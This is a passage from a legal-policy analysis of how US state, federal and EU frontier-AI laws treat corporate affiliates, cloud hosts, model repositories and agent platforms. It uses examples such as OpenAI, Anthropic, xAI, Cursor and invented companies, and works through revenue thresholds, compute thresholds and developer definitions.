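| FRONTIER Act | Probably, if someone uses it in commerce | Unclear, though either might count as having trained the model |
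| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, at $2 per chip-hour (about $167 million of computing) | Whichever sister operates the system and offers it to others, if covered revenue is high enough |
| Ball's draft | It has no model test | Yes, if group spending reaches $1 billion |

The group's $3 billion in revenue does not help California if neither sister company is a frontier developer, because affiliates' revenue only determines whether a frontier developer counts as a large one.

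California's best reply would be that the parent is the developer. A parent that planned both stages, booked the chips and told A when to hand over the weights could itself have initiated the training and intended to use enough computing power. The Supreme Court applied a similar distinction in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), holding that a parent company is liable as an operator if it runs a polluting plant itself, but not merely because it owns the subsidiary that does. A parent that did not direct its laboratories' work would therefore be hard to treat as the developer, though such a parent would be unlikely to split a training run between them.

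New York's approach is more direct. Sister companies easily fit its "group of persons acting in concert", because one controller can instruct both. The Kill Switch Act avoids the problem because its model test depends on what the system's computing power would cost, regardless of who used that power.

California could close the gap by counting computing that a person "and its affiliates" used to train the same model. Counting a group's entire computing budget instead would needlessly cover some groups that have no frontier model. For example, if three laboratories in a group each trained a separate model with 4 × 10^25 operations, the group would have used 1.2 × 10^26 in all without training a frontier model.

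The duty stays with the developer under all three state laws. If the training subsidiary in the opening example counts as large because of its parent's and sister's revenue, it must write the framework, and the state would seek any penalty from it, even though it earns nothing. Its parent has no duty to pay for the safety work or follow the framework. A parent would rarely let a subsidiary that holds its best model go bankrupt over a $1 million penalty, but it could abandon one that had already transferred the weights to a sister company.

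SB 53 has different reporting rules for "internal use" of a model and for making it available to "a third party", but it doesn't specify which apply when the user is a sister company. Since the sisters are separate legal persons, "third party" seems the more natural reading, and the laboratory would then have to publish a report before anyone outside its own staff used the model. A group would prefer to call the sister's use internal and file a confidential summary.

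Ball's draft comes closer to placing the duty on whoever makes the decisions. It defines a developer as someone who determines the training objectives and "performs or directs" the training or release, so a parent that directs its subsidiary's work is itself a developer.

### Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google DeepMind is the simple case because Alphabet wholly owns Google and DeepMind is part of that group, so they are affiliates under any of the percentage tests. The legal developer of a particular Gemini model could be a British or an American company, which may affect who signs the documents but not whether the developer counts as large. Even the FRONTIER Act's odd definition would make little difference, because Alphabet holds Google through an intermediate company and Google is rich enough to count as large without Alphabet.

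OpenAI's structure separates ownership from control. When it reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation received about 26% of the new company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation also got the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation therefore controls the company under both the securities test and Ball's.

Whether Microsoft counts as OpenAI's controller or affiliate depends on the test. It has no majority and cannot choose the board, so it would not be the controller under the merger and tax tests. Its 27% is above Ball's 25% line if the shares count as "voting interests", which is debatable when another shareholder chooses the directors. A 27% stake falls below 25% once new shares make up about 7.4% of the enlarged total, and OpenAI has raised more money since the reorganisation. Microsoft may therefore have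 stopped being an affiliate under this test without selling any shares or losing any influence.

Neither answer changes OpenAI's legal status, because its own revenue is far above $500 million. The foundation matters more in determining who bears the duties. Its safety committee oversees the company's releases, and its power over the board lets it make the final decision. But the state laws treat the company that does the training as the developer, so the foundation could overrule the company's safety staff without breaching a framework duty of its own.

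Amazon and Google both own large minority stakes in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. According to court documents reported in 2025, Google owned about 14%, could own no more than 15%, and had no voting rights or board seat. Amazon had invested $8 billion by then and also held non-voting shares. Later funding rounds have changed the percentages, but neither investor meets a test based on voting power as long as its shares carry no votes. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the strongest claim to control the company because it has the right to elect a majority of the directors, though it has no financial stake. The trust sells nothing, so including it in the group would not increase the group's revenue.

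A company that supplies a laboratory's chips arguably still has influence over it. In banking, the Federal Reserve presumes control where an investor has 10% to 15% of a company's votes and its dealings with the company make up at least 5% of the company's annual revenue or expenses. A cloud company with voting shares in a laboratory could easily meet the 5% condition, since computing is often a laboratory's largest expense. Google and Amazon would fall outside the presumption only because they hold non-voting shares. None of the AI texts has a rule of this kind, although Ball's "controlling influence" could develop into one.

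These stakes make little difference to companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic, but they could matter for a laboratory with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, whose investors reportedly include Alphabet and Nvidia, would meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition if either investor controlled it. A small investment would not have that effect, and the sizes of the two stakes are not public.

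### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, and later bought the coding company Cursor. Elon Musk has long held most of SpaceX's votes. The three companies are therefore one commonly controlled group, and under the state laws SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellite internet counts toward xAI's size. If SpaceX absorbed xAI into its own legal entity, SpaceX would be the developer of later models, and that revenue would count without the affiliate rule.

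Joining the group does not make Cursor a frontier developer, though its revenue counts towards xAI's total. The purchase has a more direct effect under the Kill Switch Act. If Cursor and xAI both earn money from the same covered system, the Act counts their combined revenue from that system for each company.

The state rules could fail when sister companies build a model together. For example, xAI might train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and Cursor might use another 2 × 10^25 to adapt it for programming, then release the result. A frontier developer that released such a substantially modified model in California would have to publish a transparency report. But Cursor isn't a frontier developer on the narrower reading of the developer test, and xAI didn't deploy the modified version. If a sister company counts as a "third party", the state could insist that xAI publish a report when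 it gives Cursor the original model, but that report would describe the original weights rather than the modified ones.

Musk also runs Tesla, where he is the largest shareholder but holds far less than a majority. The merger test would leave Tesla out of the group, but the securities test might include it, depending on how much power he has in practice. Including Tesla would hardly matter in California, where SpaceX's revenue is enough to meet the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, Tesla's spending on self-driving software could help push xAI over the $10 billion threshold for a very large developer, which requires an outside verifier.

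### When control changes during the year

The state laws use the preceding calendar year's revenue, but they don't specify whether to count the developer's current affiliates or the affiliates it had that year.

Suppose a laboratory earned $50 million in 2026, and on 10 July 2027 a company that earned $2 billion in 2026 buys it. The laboratory becomes large that day if current affiliates count, but stays small until January 2028 if only last year's affiliates count. The first reading seems better, because a company that bought the laboratory is one of "its affiliates" in ordinary English. Under that reading, however, if the company sold the laboratory to its managers the following summer, the laboratory would immediately stop being large, even though its staff and model were the same.

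A law could count every entity that was an affiliate at any point in the measuring period, as well as current affiliates. This would stop a group from selling its laboratory just before a release to avoid being covered, then buying it back afterwards. It would also burden a laboratory that had become genuinely independent, though only for about a year.

The FRONTIER Act has the same ambiguity, but its monthly test and 90-day grace period make it matter less. If the bill had been law for a year and the laboratory met its thresholds after the July purchase, the laboratory would have until 30 October to publish its framework. SB 53 has no grace period. A sale also affects a spending test less than a revenue test, because a laboratory that spent $1 billion under its old owner has still spent it under the new one.

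### What RAISE would reveal about owners

New York's ownership requirements are stricter than California's. A large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, and the National Law Review guide reports that registrations are due by 1 January 2027. Illinois's engrossed text has a similar rule but requires renewal every year, while New York requires it every two years. Both require earlier renewal if the model is transferred or the reported information changes materially. New York's penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day, and a laboratory that became a large frontier developer through a takeover could in theory owe it from the day the deal closed.

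If the developer or its ultimate parent is a private company, the statement must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the past five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of 50% or more. The higher threshold makes some sense because federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to report their stakes. But a company that now lists a dozen owners in its New York statement could have none to list after going public.

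The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* summarises this as a duty to identify "ownership structure". The statutory list is narrower than that phrase suggests, because it covers who owns the developer, not who controls it. OpenAI's foundation would appear on the list because it owns about a quarter of a private company. Anthropic's trust might not, because it owns no financial interest, although it can elect most of the board. A founder with 40% of a publicly traded company's shares and 80% of its votes might also be left off, depending on whether "interest" means shares or votes.

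The statement also doesn't have to list sister companies or their revenue, which an official would need to check the size test. New York's office could ask for both, because it may decide what other information the form requires. Even then, only large frontier developers have to file, so a laboratory that wrongly concluded it had no affiliates would classify itself as small and not file.

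## Cloud hosts and model-hosting platforms

A laboratory can depend heavily on companies that neither own it nor belong to its group. Hosts sell at least three different services. A training host rents out the computers on which a customer trains a model. A reseller sells access to a finished model that someone else trained, usually by running a copy on its own machines and charging for use. A repository stores weights for other people to download, as Hugging Face does. (A service that adds tools so that the model can act for the user is an agent platform as well.)

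| Instrument | Training host | Reseller | Repository | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | No | No | No | Silence: the host did not train the model |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No | No | No | Silence, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | No | Normally no | No | The definition of a provider, and an example in the Commission's guidelines |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably not | Possibly | Probably not | The definition turns on operating the model, not on training it |

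Many companies sell more than one of these services, and some also train models, so each answer applies only to the service it addresses.

### Exclusion by silence

The definitions of a frontier developer in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act don't mention hosts. They cover whoever trained the model or initiated its training, and a company that only rents out chips did neither. California's aim of covering developers at the frontier, repeated on the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, also suggests that such a company isn't covered, since renting out chips is hardly frontier development.

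The newest federal proposals don't seem to add express wording about hosts. Lau and colleagues describe changes to preemption, incident reporting and audits in the revised FRONTIER Act, but none concerning hosts. Anthropic's draft bill builds on a framework that, according to Baker Botts, would apply only to companies that train very large models, so that framework wouldn't cover a company that only hosts them. The closest thing to an express exclusion is New York's exemption for Empire AI, which runs shared computers for universities in the state, but it covers only that named body.

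A law that doesn't mention hosts is clear enough in the ordinary case, but it leaves some doubt where the host does more than supply machines. Many cloud companies offer managed training, in which the customer chooses a model and uploads data, and the host's software runs the training. The most natural reading is that the customer "trained" the resulting model, since it decided what to train and why. But the host's software started the run on the host's chips, so a literal reader could argue that the host initiated the training and used the computing power.

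New York and Illinois treat a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person. If a cloud company's engineers spend six months designing a cluster for one laboratory and keeping its training run going, someone could therefore argue that the two companies trained the model together. That argument seems weak if the cloud company has no say over the model, but more plausible if the two companies share the finished weights.

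A legislature could remove most of this doubt with one sentence:

> A person is not a frontier developer of a model merely because it supplies computing, storage or access for a model that another person trains.

The words "of a model" make the exemption apply model by model. A clause that exempted "cloud providers" would also exempt Google and Amazon for the models they train themselves. Because of the word "merely", a court could still find that a supposed host had been a partner in the training.

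### Who deploys a model that a cloud company sells

The state laws require a transparency report from a developer when it deploys a frontier model. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". When a cloud company sells a laboratory's model, this happens twice, because the laboratory makes the model available to the cloud company, which then makes it available to its customers.

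The laboratory therefore probably deploys the model when it hands it over for resale, even if no customer can use it yet. An earlier handover for testing doesn't count, because the definition leaves out access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. Storing weights on rented disks doesn't count either, on the natural reading, because the cloud company isn't allowed to use them for itself. The FRONTIER Act has similar definitions, but the U.S. House of Representatives text lets a developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons send its report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and publish it later.

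The cloud company also "deploys" the model in the statutory sense, but the reporting duty applies only to frontier developers, so it does not cover a pure host. The registration requirement does not cover a pure host either. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. If a laboratory failed to file one, a cloud company that had never trained a frontier model could keep selling the laboratory's model in Chicago without itself breaking that rule.

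The federal bill's incident-reporting rules also have a gap. If a thief copies weights from a cloud company's servers, the developer must report the theft within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred. The cloud company may find out first, but the bill's reporting section doesn't require it to tell the developer. If it took three weeks to do so, the developer could still report on time. Their contract may well require faster notice, and the bill would let the cloud company report the theft as a member of the public, but neither is a statutory duty.

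European law separates the two steps more clearly. "Placing on the market" means making a model available in the EU for the first time, while later supply is only "making available". A laboratory that first offers its model in Europe through a cloud service has placed it on the market there and is its provider. The cloud company comes later in the supply chain. It would probably not become the provider even if it sold the model under its own brand, because a provider must also have developed the model or had it developed. The Act treats a company that puts its name on someone else's high-risk AI system as that system's provider, but it has no matching rule for models.

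### Uploaders and repositories

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is the model's provider. The guidelines count the upload as placing the model on the market, so the developer's duties can begin when the model first becomes available for public download. The AI Act also leaves in place the EU's general liability rules for hosting services, under which a host is usually not liable for illegal content that a user stores until the host learns of it.

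The example assumes that the uploader made the model. People also upload copies of other people's models, sometimes compressed to run on cheaper machines. Someone who merely copies a model hasn't developed it. If the original developer had already released it in Europe, that developer remains the provider. But a laboratory might clearly exclude Europe from its licence, and a student in Munich might then upload the weights to a public repository. The model would be available throughout Europe with no obvious provider until a company built it into a product for the EU market and so became its provider.

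American law reaches much the same result more directly. A laboratory that has trained a frontier model and publishes the weights has deployed it, because the definition of deployment includes "copying" among the uses it lists. The laboratory must publish its report no later than it uploads the weights. Neither the repository nor an unrelated person who uploads a second copy has any duty, and that copy can stay online even if the laboratory later takes down its own page.

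### The Kill Switch Act's covered entity

The AI Kill Switch Act never asks who trained the model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a "covered entity" is one that:

- operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- makes the technology available to a third party through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism"; and
- earns at least $500 million from it in the preceding calendar year, together with its affiliates.

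A covered technology is an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. The second item nearly describes a cloud company's catalogue of models. The bill also refers repeatedly to "a developer or operator", which suggests its drafters knew the two could be different companies. Under this wording, a large reseller can be a covered entity even if it has never trained a model.

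Halden, an invented cloud company, licenses a finished model from Larkmoor and runs it on its own servers. Training the model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $167 million at $2 per chip-hour, so the model is a covered technology. Halden's customers pay $700 million a year for it. Halden keeps a quarter, $175 million, and passes the other $525 million to Larkmoor.

Halden is a covered entity if it counts as the seller, with $700 million in gross revenue from the model, but not if it counts only as Larkmoor's agent, with $175 million. Larkmoor earns enough to be covered either way, but it might not "operate" the model if only Halden runs it. Treating Halden as an agent could therefore leave no covered entity for a model with $700 million in sales. The government could fairly reply that Larkmoor's own staff almost certainly use the model, and that this counts as operating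 it. Larkmoor also makes the model available through a hosted service, although the service is Halden's.

It is also unclear whether a reseller should combine its revenue from different models. If Halden sold six laboratories' models and earned $100 million from each, it would have $600 million from covered technologies but less than $500 million from any one of them. "Such technology" seems to refer to a single system, which would put Halden outside the bill. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle this in the yearly update of the definitions, and could also use that update to exclude resellers or include smaller ones.

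Covering resellers makes some sense given what the bill requires. A covered entity would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access and suspend particular accounts. A laboratory that has licensed copies to three cloud companies may not be able to do any of those things on those companies' machines. Each cloud company can, without knowing how the model was trained. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order "the covered entity at issue" to act, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for not complying. But an order to one cloud company might not bind the other two, so the Secretary would probably need to order all three to act at once.

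The other two kinds of host are harder to fit in. A training host operates the computers on which its customer operates the model, and it earns its income from renting hardware, not "from such technology". A repository makes weights available, perhaps through a "similar mechanism", but it doesn't run them and often earns nothing from a particular download. It could delete the page but couldn't shut down copies people had already downloaded. The exemption for non-commercial use wouldn't reliably help it, because the exemption applies only if all use is personal, academic or non-commercial, and companies download models too.

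### Separate duties for hosts

An older approach leaves hosts out of the definition of a developer and gives them duties of their own. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, contained rules for anyone who operated a "computing cluster", a set of closely networked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer and assess whether it intended to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records for the Attorney General and be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

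The veto ended those rules for private hosts, and SB 53, which the California State Assembly analysis calls "much narrower than its predecessor", did not revive them. SB 53 did keep SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public cloud for AI research, and sets up a consortium to develop a framework for it.

The federal government tried something similar in January 2024, when the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal relied on two executive orders, including Biden's Executive Order 14110. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the aim was to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud infrastructure against the United States.

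AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the proposed rule, which would have required cloud companies to collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used for access before opening an account. Companies would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. A separate section covered reporting of large AI training runs. The rule would not have applied if the customer and all its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who substantially controlled it or owned at least 25%, were American. A foreigner therefore could not have avoided the rule by setting up and controlling a Delaware company, but American laboratories would not have been covered.

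The proposal covered services that let customers run software "that is not predefined". This description fits a training host well, but not a reseller, whose customers send questions to a finished model, or a repository that only stores files. Such a rule would identify some of the people training large models but few of the people using them.

Hosting companies objected to having to judge what their customers were training. The hosting industry's trade group, i2Coalition, argued that hosts should be able to rely on a customer's own certification about its AI models, according to the table of contents of its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). AGORA still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, two months after Trump rescinded Biden's order. No final version appears to have followed.

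Export controls brought back duties for hosts in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally* (2026) explains that earlier guidance had treated renting out computing capacity as outside the export rules, because the host doesn't send the user any chips, software or technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new interim rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

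A chip that performs 10^15 16-bit operations a second scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit equals 750 such chips. If they did useful work 40% of the time, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The export rule therefore applies to much less computing power than a frontier training run needs. Such a low limit is workable because the rule covers only customers from particular countries.

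A data centre can apply most of the rule's limit from its own contracts, which is an advantage over the model tests in AI law. It knows how many chips it rents to each customer, even if it doesn't know what they are computing. Finding out who ultimately owns the customer is harder. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries, and that data centres already providing access above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also applies where remote access is used to train or supply models for companies from those countries, so the data centre may need to know about the work as well as the customer. A cloud company with an American customer like Larkmoor would have no obligations under the rule.

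### The case for leaving hosts out

Hosts usually say that they don't know what their customers are training. That is partly true, and simple arithmetic shows how far. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so 10^26 operations take at least 27.8 million chip-hours. A customer that has rented fewer hours than that, and no other chips, can't have crossed the American threshold. (The figure would be lower for chips that run faster at lower precision.)

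A customer that has rented more may or may not have crossed the threshold. At 40% efficiency, a training run that reaches the threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, and the customer might have spent many of its hours answering users' questions instead of training. A customer could also rent 25 million hours from each of three cloud companies, and each company would conclude from its own records that the customer was below the threshold. So billing records can show that most customers are not frontier developers, but they can't show that a given customer is one. They would still be a useful check on the certifications that the hosting industry wanted to rely on, because a host could question a customer that had rented 70 million chip-hours and certified that it was training nothing large.

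The objection about duplicated duties is stronger. A training host neither tests the model nor decides whether to release it. If the law required both the host and the laboratory to write a safety framework, the host would have to copy the laboratory's or invent something. Their incident reports could also conflict. These are reasons to give hosts different duties, but they don't show that hosts should have none.

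Customers also have a legitimate interest in privacy. A host that inspected what its customers were running could see medical data or a rival's research plans, and this is a greater concern when the host trains models itself. Identity checks are much less intrusive, and the 2024 proposal would have required cloud companies to restrict the identity records to people who needed them.

A host may be the only outsider that can see a very large training run while it is going on. It could hardly overlook one customer booking twenty thousand connected chips for five months, so its records are an obvious source of the outside verification that California's criteria favour. A host can also cut off a customer that ignores the law, which is useful if the customer is abroad or has no assets. The FRONTIER Act makes little use of hosts. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation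 In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could respond to an imminent catastrophic risk with an emergency order, but the order would limit only what the developer itself does with its model. Even if a foreign developer ignored the order, it would not be addressed to an American cloud company selling the same model.

A host's power to cut off access is limited, because some developers own their data centres and stopping a training run doesn't destroy the weights already saved. Even so, it is probably better to exclude hosts expressly from the definition of a frontier developer and give them a few narrow duties, triggered by the amount of computing they rent out. Those duties could be to keep records of their largest customers, tell a developer quickly if someone has stolen its weights, and stop serving a model when lawfully ordered to. The first and third resemble parts of SB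 1047's cluster rules.

### Hosts that also train models

Google trains the Gemini models and also sells Anthropic's Claude through its cloud business. Google's developer duties should apply to Gemini, and Anthropic's to Claude. The FRONTIER Act makes this division clear by placing the duty to publish a transparency report on "the frontier developer of such model". Google's shares in Anthropic would matter only if they gave Google control.

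SB 53 is less carefully drafted. It requires "a frontier developer" to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model. Google is a frontier developer, assuming that it has trained some Gemini model with more than 10^26 operations. If it offers a new frontier version of Claude to its cloud customers on the day of release, it is making a new frontier model available to third parties. Read literally, SB 53 then requires Google to publish its own report on Anthropic's model, while a cloud company that had never trained a frontier model could sell the same model without publishing a report. The engrossed Illinois text has the same wording.

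A court would probably reject that reading. The duty to write a framework covers "the large frontier developer's frontier models", and the duty to report incidents covers "its frontier models", so the law as a whole seems to be about a developer's own models. Google also couldn't say much about risk assessments it had not made. But the Legislature could remove the problem by copying the federal phrase "developer of such model".

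The same question applies to Hugging Face on a larger scale. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying the company. Hugging Face has also helped to train models. The best known is probably BLOOM, a language model whose development it coordinated with a large group of researchers in 2022. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on 366 billion tokens, which took about 3.9 × 10^23 operations, less than half a per cent of the American threshold. On that evidence, Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, and joining Nvidia's group wouldn't make it one, just as joining SpaceX's group doesn't make Cursor one.

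Nvidia is closer to qualifying as a frontier developer. It publishes the Nemotron family of models and, by its own figures, trained one of them in 2024 with 340 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens. That comes to about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold for systemic risk but below the American threshold of 10^26. If Nvidia trains a model above the American threshold, it will immediately be a large frontier developer in all three states because of its chip sales.

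Hugging Face would still have no duties of its own for the models that strangers upload, as long as it remained a separate company. If Nvidia absorbed it into the same legal entity, a frontier developer would be running a public repository. SB 53 is loosely worded, and on a literal reading Nvidia would then have to publish a transparency report each time someone else uploaded a new frontier model. Nvidia couldn't write most of those reports, and it might learn of an upload only after the first downloads.

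Under the Kill Switch Act, Hugging Face's status would depend on the service it was providing. As a repository for model downloads, it is probably outside the bill. But it also runs models for paying customers, and for those it is an operator that offers a hosted service. Revenue from that service would count together with anything Nvidia earned from the same model. Nvidia's chip revenue should not count, since customers pay for chips regardless of what they run on them. However, the bill doesn't explicitly exclude chip revenue, and if Nvidia gave away a model to sell more chips, it is unclear whether the revenue from those chips would be "from such technology".

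## Agent platforms and companies that build on others' models

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. If it outputs a command to delete a file, nothing happens unless another program carries out the command. An agent platform supplies that program. It gives the model tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and sets which tools the model may use without asking a person. It may also give the model a memory that outlasts a single conversation, let it retry after a failure, or run many copies at once. Engineers call this software a scaffold or a harness. Some platform companies also train the model to work better inside it.

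Cursor is a coding platform that now belongs to SpaceX. Its Composer 2 model can read and edit files, run commands, and search both a customer's code and the web, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A newer feature, Projects, keeps its context over months of work and uses a coordinating agent to delegate tasks to thousands of sub-agents, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in French in *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*. Projects can also monitor a team's calendar or Slack messages and start recurring work without a request.

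### What Cursor has trained

Cursor became popular as a way to use other companies' models, and it still offers them. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November and that its terminal tool now supports models from Anthropic and Google.

Cursor also trains its own models. It built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to the technical report, Cursor first continued the model's original training on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks in the same harness that its customers use. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI's hosted training and inference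 platform, according to a Moonshot statement quoted by Willison (2026).

Cursor has not published its total training compute, but it has given proportions. About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, a Cursor vice president said in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Moonshot's published figures suggest that it trained Kimi K2.5 on roughly 30 trillion tokens in all, including the training of the earlier K2 model. The usual formula then gives:

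6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 operations

On that basis, Composer 2 took about 2.3 × 10^25 operations in total and Composer 2.5 took about 3.8 × 10^25, of which Cursor contributed about 3.3 × 10^25. These estimates are rough because Cursor rounded its proportions and did not explain how it counted reinforcement learning. Even so, Composer 2.5 would reach the American threshold of 10^26 only if its true total were 2.6 times the estimate.

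According to The Decoder, Composer 2.5 nevertheless matched Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two leading models of the time, on a public coding benchmark and on Cursor's own, and Cursor charges much less for it. So a company can buy or borrow a base model, specialise it, and compete with frontier developers in one field while staying below the threshold.

Cursor's next model probably crossed the compute threshold. In May the company announced that it was training a model from scratch with SpaceXAI (the new name of xAI), using ten times as much total compute, which would be 3.8 × 10^26 based on the Composer 2.5 estimate. Fortune (2026) quotes SpaceX's statement that SpaceXAI had been "jointly training a model with Cursor". The result was probably Grok 4.5, which Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* calls the first model the two companies built together.

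Training this model may have made Cursor a frontier developer. New York's rule on persons "acting in concert" fits the arrangement well. In California, Cursor could argue that SpaceXAI used the computing power, because the training took place on SpaceXAI's machines. Training began before the purchase closed in August, so Cursor may have been a frontier developer for some months while it was still independent.

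### Where each law starts to cover a platform

Three hypothetical companies each earn $800 million a year from a service built on a single large model, whose developer spent $167 million on computing to train it.

Quillby gives accountants a chat window. It adds a short instruction to each question, sends both to the model and displays the answer. Fennick lets the model manage a customer's email and calendar, remember the customer's preferences and pay small bills. Brackwell repairs software on corporate servers. Its agents run commands without asking, make up to fifty attempts at each repair, and use a version of the model that Brackwell fine-tuned slightly through the developer's online service.

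| Company | State laws and FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quillby | Not covered | Probably covered | Provider of an AI system |
| Fennick | Not covered | Arguably covered | Provider of an AI system |
| Brackwell | Not covered, unless a fine-tuner inherits the original compute | Arguably covered | Provider of an AI system |
| Cursor, for Composer 2.5 | Not covered, since the total is below 10^26 | Probably not covered, since the computing cost too little | Provider of an AI system and probably of the model |

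The American model-based definitions leave platforms out because they depend on the number of training operations and who performed them. Giving a model an email account takes no training. Brackwell could raise its limit from fifty attempts to five thousand, or let its agents work on a power company's servers, without changing its legal status. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new feature can call for a new risk assessment, but the model's developer must do it, and the developer may not know that the platform has added the feature.

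The U.S. House of Representatives text of the Kill Switch Act reaches further, covering an entity that operates a covered technology "or operates a system that incorporates such technology". All three invented companies operate such a system, but to be covered, each must also make "such technology" available to others and earn at least $500 million from it. Quillby's customers talk to the model more or less directly, so Quillby probably meets both conditions. Fennick could argue that it sells a personal assistant, that its customers never deal with the model itself, and that much of the $800 million pays for Fennick's own software.

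The government would respond that the bill's definition of an artificial intelligence system includes software that "operates autonomously" by using AI, which describes Fennick's whole service. If developing the service "utilized" the computing that went into the model, the service is itself a covered technology and all of its revenue counts. The weakness of this reading is that the drafters would not have needed the words about incorporation if every system containing a covered model were itself a covered technology.

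The bill could therefore cover Cursor for an expensive Anthropic model sold through Cursor's app, but not for the model Cursor trained. At $2 per chip-hour and the efficiency assumed earlier, 3.8 × 10^25 operations cost about $53 million, well below the bill's $100 million threshold. The bill also doesn't account for permissions, so a chat window that earns $500 million is easier to bring within it than an agent that earns $400 million and has full access to a company's servers.

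Only some of the bill's duties suit a platform. The Secretary of Homeland Security must consider measures that include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving its work to a backup. Brackwell could do all of these, for example by withdrawing its agents' ability to run commands. But a company under an emergency order would also have to preserve the model's weights, which Brackwell has never had.

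### The European category for systems

European law distinguishes a model from a system built on it, and each has its own provider. A company that builds a model into a product and sells it under its own name is the provider of an AI system, even if another company made the model. The model's provider must give that company documentation explaining what the model can and cannot do.

The European category of system provider covers every platform in the table, regardless of how much freedom each gives its agents. A provider's duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. Fennick would have to make sure that people who exchange emails with its agent know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. If Fennick sold the same service for sorting job applications, the Act would class the system as high-risk and require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Brackwell's agents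 act with much less supervision, but repairing software is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Brackwell would have few duties unless its product served as, for example, a safety component of a power grid.

Cursor would also have duties in Europe. It used more than five times the compute behind Kimi K2.5, and a modifier normally becomes a model provider at one-third of the original model's compute. The total also exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, so Composer 2.5 would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities under the Act. Cursor could argue that the model is no longer general-purpose, since the technical report describes Composer as "specializing entirely on coding ability". That argument seems doubtful, because a model trained to write code can usually still write about other things.

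### One model, two scores

The case for regulating platforms is stronger if the software around a model, called a harness, changes what the model can do. ARC-AGI-3 provides unusually clear evidence that it does. This benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out each game's rules and goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results for one model in two harnesses.

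ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
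| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column, but they come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

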